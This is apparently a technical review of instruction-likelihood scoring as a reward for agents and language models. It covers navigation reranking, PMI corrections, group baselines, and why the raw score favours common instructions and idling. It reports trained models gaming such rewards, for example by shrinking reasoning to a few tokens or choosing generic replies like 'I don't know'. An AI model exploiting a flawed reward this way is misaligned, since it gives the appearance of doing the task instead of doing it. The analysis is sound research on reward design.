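# Why scoring behaviour by the likelihood of the instruction rewards generic and degenerate behaviour

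## What the instruction-likelihood score is and where it has been used

Instruction-likelihood scoring is a way of judging how well an artificial agent has carried out an instruction given in words. The agent might be a robot arm, a program moving through a simulated building, or a language model searching the web. A second model takes in a record of what the agent did and assigns a probability to the instruction given that record. The method assumes that a higher probability means a better match between behaviour and instruction. Researchers have used this probability to pick the best of several candidate behaviours and as a reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries different actions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more frequent.

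The score is easy to compute, and nobody has to judge whether the agent succeeded. Without correction, though, it can favour common instructions, idling, stereotyped behaviour, and behaviour that resembles the task without finishing it. Most of these faults come from exactly how the score is defined.

### Computing the score

A trajectory, τ, is the record of what an agent saw and did in one attempt, as video frames, actions or text. The instruction, g, is the exact string of words that states the task, so "open the drawer" and "pull the drawer open" are different instructions even though they ask for the same thing. The scoring model reads the trajectory and assigns probabilities to instructions.

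Language models handle text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some context, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Scoring an instruction does not require the model to write anything. One feeds in the trajectory followed by the instruction, and at each position reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole string, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

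log p(g | τ) = log p(g₁ | τ) + log p(g₂ | τ, g₁) + … + log p(gₙ | τ, g₁, …, gₙ₋₁)

This sum is the raw score, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Since no probability exceeds 1, the score is never above zero, and values nearer zero are better. Raising the score by one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72, and raising it by 2.3 nats multiplies it by about ten.

Suppose a video shows a robot arm opening a drawer, and the instruction is "open the drawer", with one token per word. The scoring model might give "open" a probability of 0.10 as the first word, "the" 0.60 after "open", and "drawer" 0.50 after "open the" (these figures are invented). The probability of the instruction is then 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.03, and the raw score is −2.303 − 0.511 − 0.693 = −3.507 nats. If the arm opens a cupboard instead, the first two words might keep their probabilities while "drawer"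 falls to 0.05. The score would then drop to −5.809 nats because of that one word.

### Why the score runs from behaviour to words

It may seem more natural to ask how probable the behaviour is, given the instruction. The case for turning the question round comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context and communicative purpose shape meaning. Someone had a route in mind and chose words to describe it. A listener hears only the words and has to work back to the route. With r for the route and d for the description, Bayes' rule gives

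P(r | d) = P(d | r) · P(r) / P(d)

The denominator is the same for every candidate route. If the listener also has no prior reason to favour one route over another, so that P(r) is uniform, then P(r | d) and P(d | r) rank the routes in the same order. The best route is the one most likely to have led a speaker to say these words. Statisticians call P(d | r), read as a function of r, the likelihood of r, hence the score's name.

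The assumption of a uniform prior can change which route wins. Suppose route A would have produced the description with probability 0.02 and route B with probability 0.01. A wins under a uniform prior, but B wins if the listener had good reason to think B three times as likely as A before hearing the description.

A separate argument, from information theory, arrives at the same quantity. An, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Search*, train language models to answer questions by searching, and want the search record to carry as much information about the question as possible. The mutual information between questions Q and trajectories T is

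I(Q; T) = H(Q) − H(Q | T)

where H(Q) is the uncertainty about the question beforehand and H(Q | T) is what remains once the trajectory is known. The agent cannot change H(Q), which depends only on the set of questions. It can only lower H(Q | T), and that is the same as raising the average of log P(q | τ), the raw score with a question in place of the instruction. Nobody can compute the true P(q | τ), so a fixed pre-trained model stands in for it. The average score under a stand-in can understate the information in the trajectories but never overstate it.

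### Choosing among routes

In *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) applied the listener's reasoning to the Room-to-Room benchmark, which contains 7,189 routes through models of real buildings. Each route has three human-written instructions, which average 29 words. The agent starts at a given point, reads an instruction, moves from viewpoint to viewpoint and decides when to stop. It succeeds if it stops within three metres of the target.

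Fried and colleagues train two networks. The follower produces a route from an instruction, and the speaker produces an instruction from a route, word by word. At test time the follower proposes up to 40 candidate routes. For each one the speaker computes the probability of the instruction the agent actually received, and the system picks the route with the highest value of

P_S(d | r)^λ · P_F(r | d)^(1−λ)

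where P_S is the speaker's probability and P_F the follower's. In logarithms this is a weighted average of the two models' scores. At λ = 1 only the raw score counts, and at λ = 0 only the follower's own opinion does. The best results came at λ = 0.95, and dropping the follower's term altogether cost little.

Choosing among the follower's candidate routes by the speaker's score instead of the follower's own raised the success rate from 30.5% to 39.3% in buildings absent from the training data, and from 49.0% to 57.2% in familiar ones. Without the candidate search, the same follower succeeded on 24.6% of instructions in unseen buildings, so the search added 5.9 points there and the speaker's score added 8.8. In one example, the instruction is to go through a door on the right and stop in front of a bed. The follower alone takes the wrong door and stops at a table that looks rather like a bed.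 When the speaker's score is used, the system chooses the route that ends at the bed.

This is probably the clearest success the raw score has had, but every candidate was a route that the follower had already rated as a plausible reading of the instruction. Fried and colleagues did not search all possible routes for the highest score. They thought this would be infeasible, and possibly undesirable because the networks' probabilities may be unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. The experiment therefore supports using the score to choose among sensible attempts, but doesn't show that it works for arbitrary behaviour.

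### From ranking to reward

A practical drawback of reranking is that something has to explore the candidates before the system can choose one. In the version that Fried and colleagues entered in a public competition, where the search had to be physically plausible, the recorded path averaged 1,257 metres, compared with about 12 metres for people doing the same task.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, used the score as a training reward, so the agent walks only one route at test time. Like the speaker, their scoring model, the matching critic, has one part that encodes the trajectory and another that assigns probabilities to the words of the instruction. It learns from human demonstrations paired with their instructions. Its weights then stay frozen while the agent trains, so the reward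 remains a fixed function of route and instruction.

The critic's reward is the probability of the instruction given the trajectory, normalised by the number of words. Without some such step, the probability would usually be too small to use as a reward. At an average of 0.5 per word, a 29-word instruction has a total probability of about two in a billion. Wang and colleagues report rewards a little above 0.5 for sample routes, which makes sense only on a per-word scale.

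This reward never acts alone in the main training procedure. The environment supplies one too: at each step the agent earns the distance by which it has closed in on the target, and at the end it earns 1 if it stops within three metres. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.95 per step. The quantity that drives learning is the sum

A = R_extr + δ · R_intr

where R_extr is the environment's reward, R_intr the critic's, and δ a weight. Training raises the probability of each action in proportion to A.

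Wang and colleagues measured the critic's contribution by removing its reward and training again. They then removed the environment's reward as well, which left an agent that only imitates demonstrations.

| Training signal | Success, unseen buildings | Success, seen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward and critic's reward | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| Environment reward only | 40.6% | 67.6% |
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 37.7% | 66.9% |

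Adding the critic's reward gains 1.9 points in unseen buildings and nothing in seen ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent needs more supervision in buildings it has not explored, and that the critic provides some. That is plausible, but the effect is small and rests on one figure per condition. No condition used the critic's reward alone, so the comparison measures only what the score adds to a reward already based on the target's location. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) accordingly places the work among auxiliary rewards, which help an agent learn when the environment gives rewards, but only rarely. Wang and colleagues also use the critic to select trajectories for the agent to imitate, which is a separate use from reward.

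### What makes the score attractive

In navigation, a success signal alone is a crude measure. It counts an agent that wanders at random and happens to end up at the target as a success, even though the agent ignored the instruction, and it counts an agent that follows every step faithfully but stops slightly short as a failure. Wang and colleagues use these cases to motivate their critic, because a score over the whole instruction can rank the faithful route above the lucky one.

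The score is also dense, so it can give feedback throughout an attempt instead of once at the end, because the formula doesn't require a finished trajectory. *FoMo rewards* (Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues, 2023) presents this as an advantage and computes the score with a general-purpose language model.

The score also doesn't require anyone to label attempts as successes or failures. The scoring model is either trained on trajectories paired with descriptions or is a large pre-trained model. Training on descriptions can still take a lot of human supervision, and the matching critic depended on thousands of instructions that people had written for known routes. But descriptions are often easier to get than judgements of success, which barely exist in some fields. An and colleagues make this argument for search agents in specialised or fast-changing subjects, where reference answers are expensive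 or missing.

Finally, the method applies to any task that can be described in a sentence. A hand-written reward for "open the drawer" might track the drawer's position, which would be useless for "wipe the table". The instruction-likelihood score can be used for both tasks by changing only the instruction.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses the idea behind the instruction-likelihood score more often than the raw score itself. Of eight systems from these two years that build on this idea or a similar one, only one relies on the raw score to make a decision. These eight aren't a complete survey, but the pattern seems fairly clear.

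The exception is *LEDOM* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which works with text. It trains language models of two and seven billion parameters to predict text backwards, from the last token to the first. Given an answer, such a model can compute the probability of the prompt that preceded it. The chain rule holds in either order, so the product of backward token probabilities is a proper p(prompt | answer). Yin and colleagues combine this with the ordinary forward probability of the answer, using a weight λ much as Fried and colleagues did, to rerank candidate solutions to mathematics problems. They report gains of up to 6.6% on the 2024 AIME and 15% on the 2023 AMC, two American school competitions. Here the "trajectory" is a written solution, and the candidates again come from a model given the problem to solve.

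An and colleagues state their objective as the average raw score, but they compute a different reward. A frozen model guesses the original question from a partly masked search record, and the reward is the similarity in meaning between the guess and the real question. With one 7-billion-parameter model, agents trained this way answered 60.6% of test questions correctly on average, against 60.1% for a method that trains on reference answers. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method using reference answers did slightly better, at 64.9% to 63.6%.

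*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar substitution for ordinary chatbot responses. Its method, FLIP, has a small model guess the instruction behind a response and counts the words the guess shares with the real instruction. Across 13 small models, FLIP picked the best of four responses 34.5% of the time. Asking the same models to judge the responses directly gave 21.0% at best, which is below chance. Comparing texts also works without access to token probabilities, which the raw score requires.

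For agents that operate computers, Ying, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Iron*, infer an intent from the steps so far, then ask the model whether that intent matches the instruction. The reward is the probability that the model answers "aligned" rather than "misaligned", and it guides the choice of each action. *D&A* (2026) takes a related approach for robots. One component describes the video without being given the robot's task, and another compares that description with the instruction. The two are separated because a component that is given the intended task tends to describe the video as though the robot were doing it. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, tried the raw instruction-likelihood score on robot videos and found it less effective than asking the model whether the video completes the task.

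Other papers use the instruction likelihood in training rather than to score behaviour. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) trains a speaker to maximise log p(instruction | route), as in 2018, but uses it to write extra training data. *APT* (2026) splits a robot's policy into a prior over actions, learned from vision alone, and a likelihood of the instruction given vision and action. The second factor is the same conditional probability, with an action in place of a whole trajectory. The system learns this factor implicitly and never extracts it as a score.

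### Three comparisons

A raw score of −3.507 means little by itself. It becomes informative next to another score, and there are three ways to choose the other one. The invented drawer and cupboard videos make the options visible once each video has a score for each of two instructions:

| | "open the drawer" | "open the cupboard" |
|---|---|---|
| Video A: the arm opens the drawer | −3.51 | −6.73 |
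| Video B: the arm opens the cupboard | −5.81 | −4.02 |

Each column compares different trajectories under one instruction. For example, video A scores higher than video B as an attempt at opening the drawer. Speaker-Follower's reranking makes this kind of comparison, as does the training step in An and colleagues' method, which samples several trajectories for the same question and measures each reward against the group's average.

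Reading across a row compares different instructions for one trajectory. Video A, for example, fits "open the drawer" better than "open the cupboard". Fried and colleagues also use their speaker this way before training the follower, to generate a probable description for each of 178,000 unlabelled routes. Adding these to the training data raised the basic follower's success in unseen buildings from 19.9% to 24.6%. Ying and colleagues similarly relabel each failed attempt with a goal that it did reach.

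The remaining option is to compare different pairs of trajectory and instruction on one scale. To filter a mixed collection of demonstrations, one might keep every pair that scores above a fixed threshold, as Ying and colleagues do with their alignment reward. In the table, each video shows the task in its own instruction being completed, but the drawer pair scores −3.51 and the cupboard pair scores −4.02, so a threshold of −3.8 would keep the drawer pair and discard the cupboard pair.

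A fault can ruin one of these comparisons and leave another unaffected. Suppose the score is the sum of a(g), which depends only on the instruction, b(τ), which depends only on the trajectory, and m(τ, g), the match between them, which is the quantity of interest. Comparing two trajectories under one instruction cancels a(g) but leaves any difference in b(τ), while comparing two instructions for one trajectory cancels b(τ) but leaves any difference in a(g). In a pooled comparison, neither has to cancel. A bias towards familiar instructions is therefore harmless when a system reranks routes for a single instruction, but it can do serious damage when the system applies one threshold to many different tasks.

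## Why common instructions score high whatever the agent does

A scoring model gives every instruction some probability before it reads any trajectory. That probability is the instruction prior, p(g), and its logarithm sits inside the raw score whatever the agent does. The trajectory contributes the rest, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the change in the instruction's log-probability once the model has read the trajectory:

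PMI(g; τ) = log p(g | τ) − log p(g)

Rearranging gives

log p(g | τ) = log p(g) + PMI(g; τ)

This identity holds for good and bad scoring models alike. The term log p(g) depends only on the wording of the instruction, so behaviour affects the score only through the PMI. By Bayes' rule, the PMI also equals log p(τ | g) − log p(τ), so it is positive when the behaviour is more probable under this instruction than in general.

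### Floor and headroom

An uninformative trajectory doesn't change the instruction's probability from its prior, p(g), so its PMI is zero and its raw score is log p(g). The raw score can't exceed zero, so the PMI can't exceed −log p(g). For a common instruction, log p(g) is high, so an agent already scores well with uninformative behaviour and can gain little from more informative behaviour. A trajectory that points to a different instruction scores below log p(g).

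Suppose one instruction has a prior of 0.2 and another has a prior of 0.001. An agent attempts each equally well, meaning the trajectory is 50 times as probable if the agent was following the instruction as if it was following a different one. For the common instruction, the odds rise from 1:4 to 12.5:1, a probability of 0.926. For the rare one, they rise from 1:999 to about 1:20, a probability of 0.048.

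| | Prior 0.2 | Prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, uninformative trajectory | −1.61 | −6.91 |
| Most that behaviour can add | 1.61 | 6.91 |
| Raw score, good attempt | −0.08 | −3.04 |
| PMI, good attempt | 1.53 | 3.86 |

The good attempt at the rare task scores −3.04, worse than the −1.61 that an uninformative trajectory scores under the common instruction. To reach −1.61, a trajectory would have to make the rare instruction 200 times as probable as it was before.

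PMI fixes this failure, since both good attempts now score above zero and both uninformative ones score zero. But it still isn't neutral between instructions, because the rare one gets two and a half times the credit for equally strong evidence. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also warns that PMI tends to inflate the scores of rare texts.

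A prior of 0.2 for one exact instruction is realistic only if the scoring model has learned from a short list of tasks. If instructions are free-form, both priors would be far smaller, but the ratio between them can be just as large.

### When the prior cancels

The prior depends only on the instruction, so it cancels in any comparison of trajectories under the same instruction. For example, subtracting it would not have changed Speaker-Follower's reranking.

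Lin and colleagues took 1,000 image–caption pairs from the training data of BLIP, a model that can generate captions, and scored every caption against every image by its average log-probability per token. The highest-scoring image for a given caption was the right one 93.1% of the time, but the highest-scoring caption for a given image was right only 37.1% of the time. Dividing each score by an estimate of the caption's prior raised the latter figure to 71.7%. The same model produced all of these scores, so the gap between 93.1% and 37.1% comes from whether one compares images or captions.

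The same thing happens with video. In *Bidirectional Likelihood Estimation with Multi-Modal Large Language Models for Text-Video Retrieval*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a model to match 1,003 videos to their captions by p(caption | video). The caption with the highest prior ranked first for 374 of them. They also point out that a wrong caption beats the right one whenever its advantage in log prior is larger than the right caption's advantage in log p(video | caption). For example, if the right caption makes the video 100 times as probable but the wrong caption is 200 times as common, the wrong one ranks higher.

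Using one threshold for many tasks causes the same problem. Suppose a system keeps every trajectory with a raw score above −2. For the instruction with a prior of 0.2, it keeps uninformative trajectories. For the instruction with a prior of 0.001, it keeps a trajectory only if the trajectory makes the instruction at least 135 times as probable, so it discards the good attempt from the table. The filtered data would contain many bad attempts at common tasks and very few good attempts at rare ones.

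In reinforcement learning, the effect of log p(g) depends on who picks the instruction. If the designers assign instructions at random, the agent can't influence log p(g), and the term adds noise to training without changing its average direction. If the agent picks its own instruction, it can raise log p(g) by picking a common one. With the figures above, it would score higher by choosing the common instruction and doing nothing recognisable than by choosing the rare one and making a good attempt.

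Subtracting the prior may not be enough to solve this. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots with no task reward. Each skill has a code z in place of an instruction, a second network guesses the code from the state s that the robot reaches, and the reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), which is a PMI. The codes come from a fixed uniform distribution. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, also builds on mutual information but learns the distribution of skills during training. When Eysenbach and colleagues ran it, it soon sampled only a handful of skills, because skills that were already distinctive came up more often and only those got the practice to improve. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) uses a different rule for choosing among 20 skills and avoids the collapse, so the agent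 can still choose its own goals if the rule is right.

A constant in the reward is no longer harmless when the agent is rewarded at every step and some episodes can end early, as in Eysenbach and colleagues' setup. With 20 equally likely skills, log p(z) is −3.00, so without the correction the agent would receive a reward of −3 nats for each step in a state that reveals nothing about the skill. It would then gain by ending the episode as soon as it could. Subtracting log p(z) makes the reward in such a state zero, which is partly why they keep the term.

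### What a per-instruction baseline removes

Many current training methods remove the prior without estimating it. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning, samples a group of attempts at the same task and scores each one relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward is the raw score, both rᵢ and r̄ contain log p(g), so the subtraction removes it exactly and the numerator is the attempt's PMI minus the group's average PMI. *PearlVLA* (2026) applies this kind of baseline to robot control and gives the same reason, that it removes additive offsets that belong to the situation and not to the attempt.

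Dividing by s is riskier. It compensates for headroom, because raw scores for a common instruction may differ by only a few tenths of a nat, and the division scales those differences up to match those of a rare instruction. But it scales up the scoring model's errors by the same factor. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out an extreme case. In a group of eight where seven rewards are equal and one is very slightly higher, the higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, the same as for one complete success and seven complete failures. *GradAlign* (2026) points out that with only two attempts in the group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference.

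Scoring noise probably affects common instructions the most. Suppose the scoring model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, while the real differences between attempts have one of 0.1 nats for a common instruction and 1 nat for a rare one. Noise then makes up half the variance in the common group and about 1% in the rare group, yet after the division both groups influence the agent's training equally. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for training agents that, other things equal, the lower bound on the noise in the normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

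The obvious fix is to subtract the mean and skip the division, as in the GRPO variant introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this change with a learned reward model, whose scores are continuous and noisy. Skipping the division raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. The raw score is also continuous and noisy, so the AlpacaEval result seems more relevant.

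A group baseline also needs several attempts at the same instruction, so it can't help someone who has only one trajectory per task and has to decide which to keep.

### "I don't know"

Researchers on dialogue systems met this problem years earlier. Neural chatbots of the mid-2010s chose the reply with the highest p(reply | message). Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five". "I don't know" was also its top reply to "What are you doing?" and "what is your name?". Across the test set, four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its output.

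In dialogue generation, the reply corresponds to the instruction, because it is the text whose probability the model computes, and the message corresponds to the trajectory. The system can choose the reply, so the reply's prior probability doesn't cancel. "I don't know" fits almost any question and was common in the training data. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) notes that this reply gives almost no information about the question, because it can answer nearly any question.

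Li and colleagues proposed mutual information as the cure. Their objective is

log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

where λ sets how strongly to penalise generic replies. At λ = 1 this is the PMI. Bayes' rule turns it into an equivalent form, up to a constant for each message:

(1 − λ) log p(reply | message) + λ log p(message | reply)

This has the same form as Speaker-Follower's reranking formula, in which the instruction is given, like the message, and the system chooses a route, like the reply. So p(message | reply) corresponds to the instruction-likelihood score, and here it corrects generic output. A text's prior cancels when the text is given and candidates are scored by how well they explain it, but not when the system chooses the text.

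On Twitter conversations, the second form raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22, and raised the share of distinct word pairs in the output from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges also preferred its replies to the baseline's by a modest margin.

The first form penalised fluent text along with other probable text, so the system began to choose ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words. Any system that searches over instructions for the highest PMI risks the same problem, because a strange wording has a very low prior and so can reach a very high PMI. The risk is smaller when people have written the instructions in advance.

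### Crediting single actions

PMI is also now used to train agents. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses it to score each reasoning step by how much the step changes the probability of a target answer. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents that operate GitHub, the note-taking application Notion and PostgreSQL databases.

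They start with about 8,500 trajectories in which a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, attempted tasks that it had proposed for itself. Most attempts failed. A language model therefore rewrites each instruction to match what the trajectory achieved. Then the method works out how much each action contributed. Let L∅ be the negative log-likelihood of the rewritten instruction with no context, and Lₜ the same quantity once the scoring model has read the actions and results up to step t, counting from zero. The credits are

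w₀ = L∅ − L₀, and wₜ = Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ for each later step

The credits for the individual actions sum to L∅ − L_T, where T is the last step, because the intermediate terms cancel. This sum equals log p(g | τ) − log p(g), the PMI of the whole trajectory. The prior p(g) enters only through L∅, so it affects only the first action's credit.

Suppose the instruction's negative log-likelihood is 40 nats with no context (L∅), then 25, 27 and 14 after three successive actions. Each action's credit is the drop it produces, so the credits are 15, −2 and 13, which sum to 40 − 14 = 26. If L∅ were estimated at 50 instead, the first credit would be 25 and the others wouldn't change.

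Lyu and colleagues don't train on these credits directly, though. They set negative credits to zero, divide by the largest credit in the trajectory and multiply by two. The example's weights come out as 2, 0 and 1.73. With L∅ at 50, they become 2, 0 and 1.04. An error in the prior therefore reaches the later actions after all, by way of the division. (Their code also averages over the instruction's tokens, but the division cancels that.)

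The agent then learns to imitate its own actions in proportion to their weights. On average across the three applications, the share of test tasks it fully completed rose from 9.5% to 18.2%. Ordinary training on the same trajectories reached 10.3%, and training only on those that a language model judged successful reached 12.3%. The much larger Qwen3-235B, without this training, completed 15.9%.

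Tests on Notion separate the contributions of the rewritten instructions and the weights:

| Instruction | Weight of each action | Tasks completed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PMI | 7.1% | 65.6 |
| Rewritten | Language model's rating | 7.1% | 54.7 |
| Rewritten | Equal | 10.7% | 61.6 |
| Rewritten | PMI | 14.2% | 70.1 |

PMI weights beat equal weights by 3.5 points on completion and 8.5 points on partial credit. The completion rates are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests 28 test tasks, so the 3.5-point gain is probably a single task. The partial-credit gain is better evidence. Neither gain shows whether subtracting the prior helps, because changing L∅ would change only the first credit.

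Lyu and colleagues also argue that the weights protect against badly rewritten instructions, because a trajectory that doesn't match its instruction earns low credits and so has little influence on training. They do find lower raw credits for pairs that GPT-5 classed as mismatched. But the division removes much of this protection. A trajectory with credits of 0.02 and 0.01 ends up with weights of 2 and 1, just like one with credits of 20 and 10. Only zero and negative credits stay suppressed. Dividing by the spread in GRPO has the same weakness.

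### Estimating the prior

Computing PMI requires an estimate of p(g). If the estimate of log p(g) is too high by some amount, the PMI is too low by the same amount. This error does no harm under one fixed instruction, but across instructions it replaces the bias toward common instructions with a new one.

AgentBrew uses the estimate that takes the least compute, which is to give the scoring model the instruction with nothing before it. But language models have little training in predicting a fragment of text with no context, and *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) found that such estimates "vary wildly". It instead puts a short prompt typical of the task before the text, a correction known as domain-conditional PMI. For robot videos, the prompt might be "The robot's task was to". An instruction then no longer gets a low estimate merely because it would be an odd way to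 begin a document.

A model that reads images or video can also get a blank input. Ko and colleagues mask the video, and Lin and colleagues feed in images of random noise. The remaining option is to average over real inputs, using the fact that p(g) is the mean of p(g | τ) over all trajectories. Lin and colleagues compared noise with real images on two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k, by how often the right caption came top:

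| Estimate of the prior | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 19.7% | 34.6% |
| Noise images | 24.4% | 27.8% |
| The collection's own images | 46.2% | 58.7% |

On Flickr30k, the correction based on noise was worse than no correction. But on Winoground, a benchmark of deliberately confusable captions, three noise images worked slightly better than 1,000 images from the model's training data.

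One safeguard is to subtract only part of the prior, using log p(g | τ) − α log p(g) with α between 0 and 1. Tuning α on separate data raised the Flickr30k result with the noise-based estimate of the prior to 48.5%, at α = 0.43. Estimating the prior from the collection's own images gave 63.6%, at α = 0.72, so more of the prior could be subtracted when the estimate was better.

Sometimes the prior is worth keeping. In one test that Lin and colleagues used, the wrong captions were the right caption with its words shuffled. The raw score picked the right caption 99.5% of the time, and fully correcting for the prior cut this to 44.5%. A version given noise instead of the image got 99.1%, so the task hardly required the image. Likewise, if some instructions really are more frequent, the prior is legitimate evidence about which one an agent was probably following. But it should not affect how we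 judge the agent's performance on an instruction it is known to have received.

Averaging over trajectories gives a misleading prior if the pool is unrepresentative. Suppose that 20 of 100 trajectories show a drawer opening, and that the probability of "open the drawer" is 0.9 given each of those and 0.01 given each of the other 80. The mean is 0.188, so a new video for which the probability is also 0.9 has a PMI of 1.57 nats. If the pool contains only successful drawer openings, the estimated prior is 0.9 and the same video has a PMI of zero.

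## Why doing nothing can outscore trying

An agent that sits still and reveals nothing about its task gets a raw score of log p(g), the log prior of the instruction. An agent that tries and fails may look as though it was doing some other task, and its score then drops below log p(g), often far below. Unless it succeeds often enough to make up for such failures, it would score higher by not trying. Subtracting the prior would not change this, because the prior is the same for any two trajectories compared under the same instruction.

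### The average trajectory scores below the prior

An instruction's prior is the average of its probability over all trajectories, with more probable trajectories counting for more:

Σ p(τ) · p(g | τ) = p(g)

The raw score uses logarithms, though, and a logarithm falls further for a drop in probability than it rises for an equal gain. Suppose one trajectory gives the instruction a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. But the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 are −0.11 and −2.30, which average −1.20. Jensen's inequality is the general rule that an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

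E[log p(g | τ)] ≤ log E[p(g | τ)] = log p(g)

An uninformative trajectory scores exactly log p(g). The average trajectory scores lower by D(p(τ) ‖ p(τ | g)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much trajectories in general differ from those of agents following g. This gap is zero only if no trajectory carries any information about the instruction, and it grows as the task becomes more distinctive.

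This average covers agents following every instruction, not just g. For agents that are following g, the inequality reverses:

E[log p(g | τ), given g] = log p(g) + D(p(τ | g) ‖ p(τ))

A divergence is never negative, so an agent that behaves as the scoring model expects of someone following g will on average score at least as well as one that idles. Agents that fall short of this expectation, as most do early in training, can score worse than idling.

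The argument assumes that the scoring model is consistent, meaning that p(g) and p(g | τ) come from a single joint distribution over instructions and trajectories. Real language models only approximate this. The argument also assumes that idling leaves the instruction's probability at its prior. This prior must be conditional on the opening scene, because a table with a drawer and no cupboard already makes "open the drawer" more likely. The agent usually can't choose where it starts, and the derivation still holds if every probability is conditional on the scene.

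### How often an agent must succeed

Suppose idling leaves the instruction at a probability of 0.5, success raises it to 0.9, and a failure that looks like another task lowers it to 0.01. If the agent succeeds with probability s, trying beats idling on the log score when

s · log 0.9 + (1 − s) · log 0.01 > log 0.5

which requires s to be above about 87%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time averages −1.01, against −0.69 for an agent that never moves. With plain probabilities in place of logarithms, the condition becomes 0.9s + 0.01(1 − s) > 0.5, and trying pays above about 55%.

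The 55% figure is the share of trajectories that must look like successes for the probabilities to average 0.5, if the scoring model's trajectories include only these two kinds besides idling. By Bayes' rule, the model then gives agents following this instruction about a 99% chance of success. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time does far better than trajectories in general, but the log score penalises it for falling well short of 99%.

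The break-even rate depends on how misleading the failures are:

| Probability of the instruction after a failure | Break-even success rate, log score | Break-even success rate, plain probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 56% |

As that probability approaches zero, the log score's break-even rate approaches 100%, while the other rate never exceeds 56%. A clumsy attempt doesn't do this harm if it is still recognisable as the right task, because it can raise the instruction's probability above the prior.

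A prior of 0.5 also gives idling a higher score than it would get with a free-form instruction. The probability of such an instruction might be one in a billion given idling, one in a thousand given success and one in a trillion given failure. Trying then has a higher average log score than idling if it succeeds more than 33% of the time, and a higher average probability if it succeeds more than about one time in a million.

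### Dropping the logarithm

These figures suggest using plain probabilities as the reward, but a long text's probability is usually too small to be useful. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on a related problem. They trained three-billion-parameter language models to write out their reasoning before answering, and rewarded the reasoning according to how probable it made a reference answer. The reasoning corresponds to the trajectory and the answer to the instruction, so writing almost no reasoning is the closest equivalent to idling.

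On mathematical proofs, where the answers are long, the log reward cut one model's reasoning from 474 tokens to 9. The plain-probability reward left it at 470, but the model learned essentially nothing. On short-answer mathematics problems, the log reward shortened reasoning early in training, but it then recovered to 299 tokens, compared with 327 before training.

Jensen's inequality can't fully explain the collapse on proofs. The log reward penalises reasoning that varies in quality, and empty reasoning avoids that penalty. But one variant took the logarithm only after averaging the probability over a group of attempts, so a single bad attempt lowered the reward much less, and the same model's reasoning still fell to 34 tokens. With a reward that averaged the plain probabilities of the answer's tokens, it fell to 9. On Alpaca, a set of general requests, even rewarding the plain probability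 of the whole answer shortened reasoning from 134 tokens to 59.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation, but they found that, before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the answer. In their experiments the model in training also does the scoring, so it can learn to predict the answer without any reasoning. This cannot happen when a frozen model scores a robot.

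### The frozen-frame test

The most direct measurements for robots are from 2023, when Lubana and colleagues tested the raw score on recordings of a simulated arm. A vision model with 300 million parameters turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a language model with one billion parameters computes the probability of the instruction. Both models are small by current standards, and both stay frozen. The only trained part is the interface, a one-layer transformer that converts the vision model's output into a form the language model can use.

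The recordings come from VIMABench, a set of tabletop tasks whose instructions mix words with pictures. Lubana and colleagues replaced the pictures with descriptions such as "blue-green polka-dotted flower", which was practical for seven of the thirteen tasks. A scripted controller with access to the objects' exact positions performed the tasks. About 270,000 of its trajectories were used to train the interface and about 30,000 to test it.

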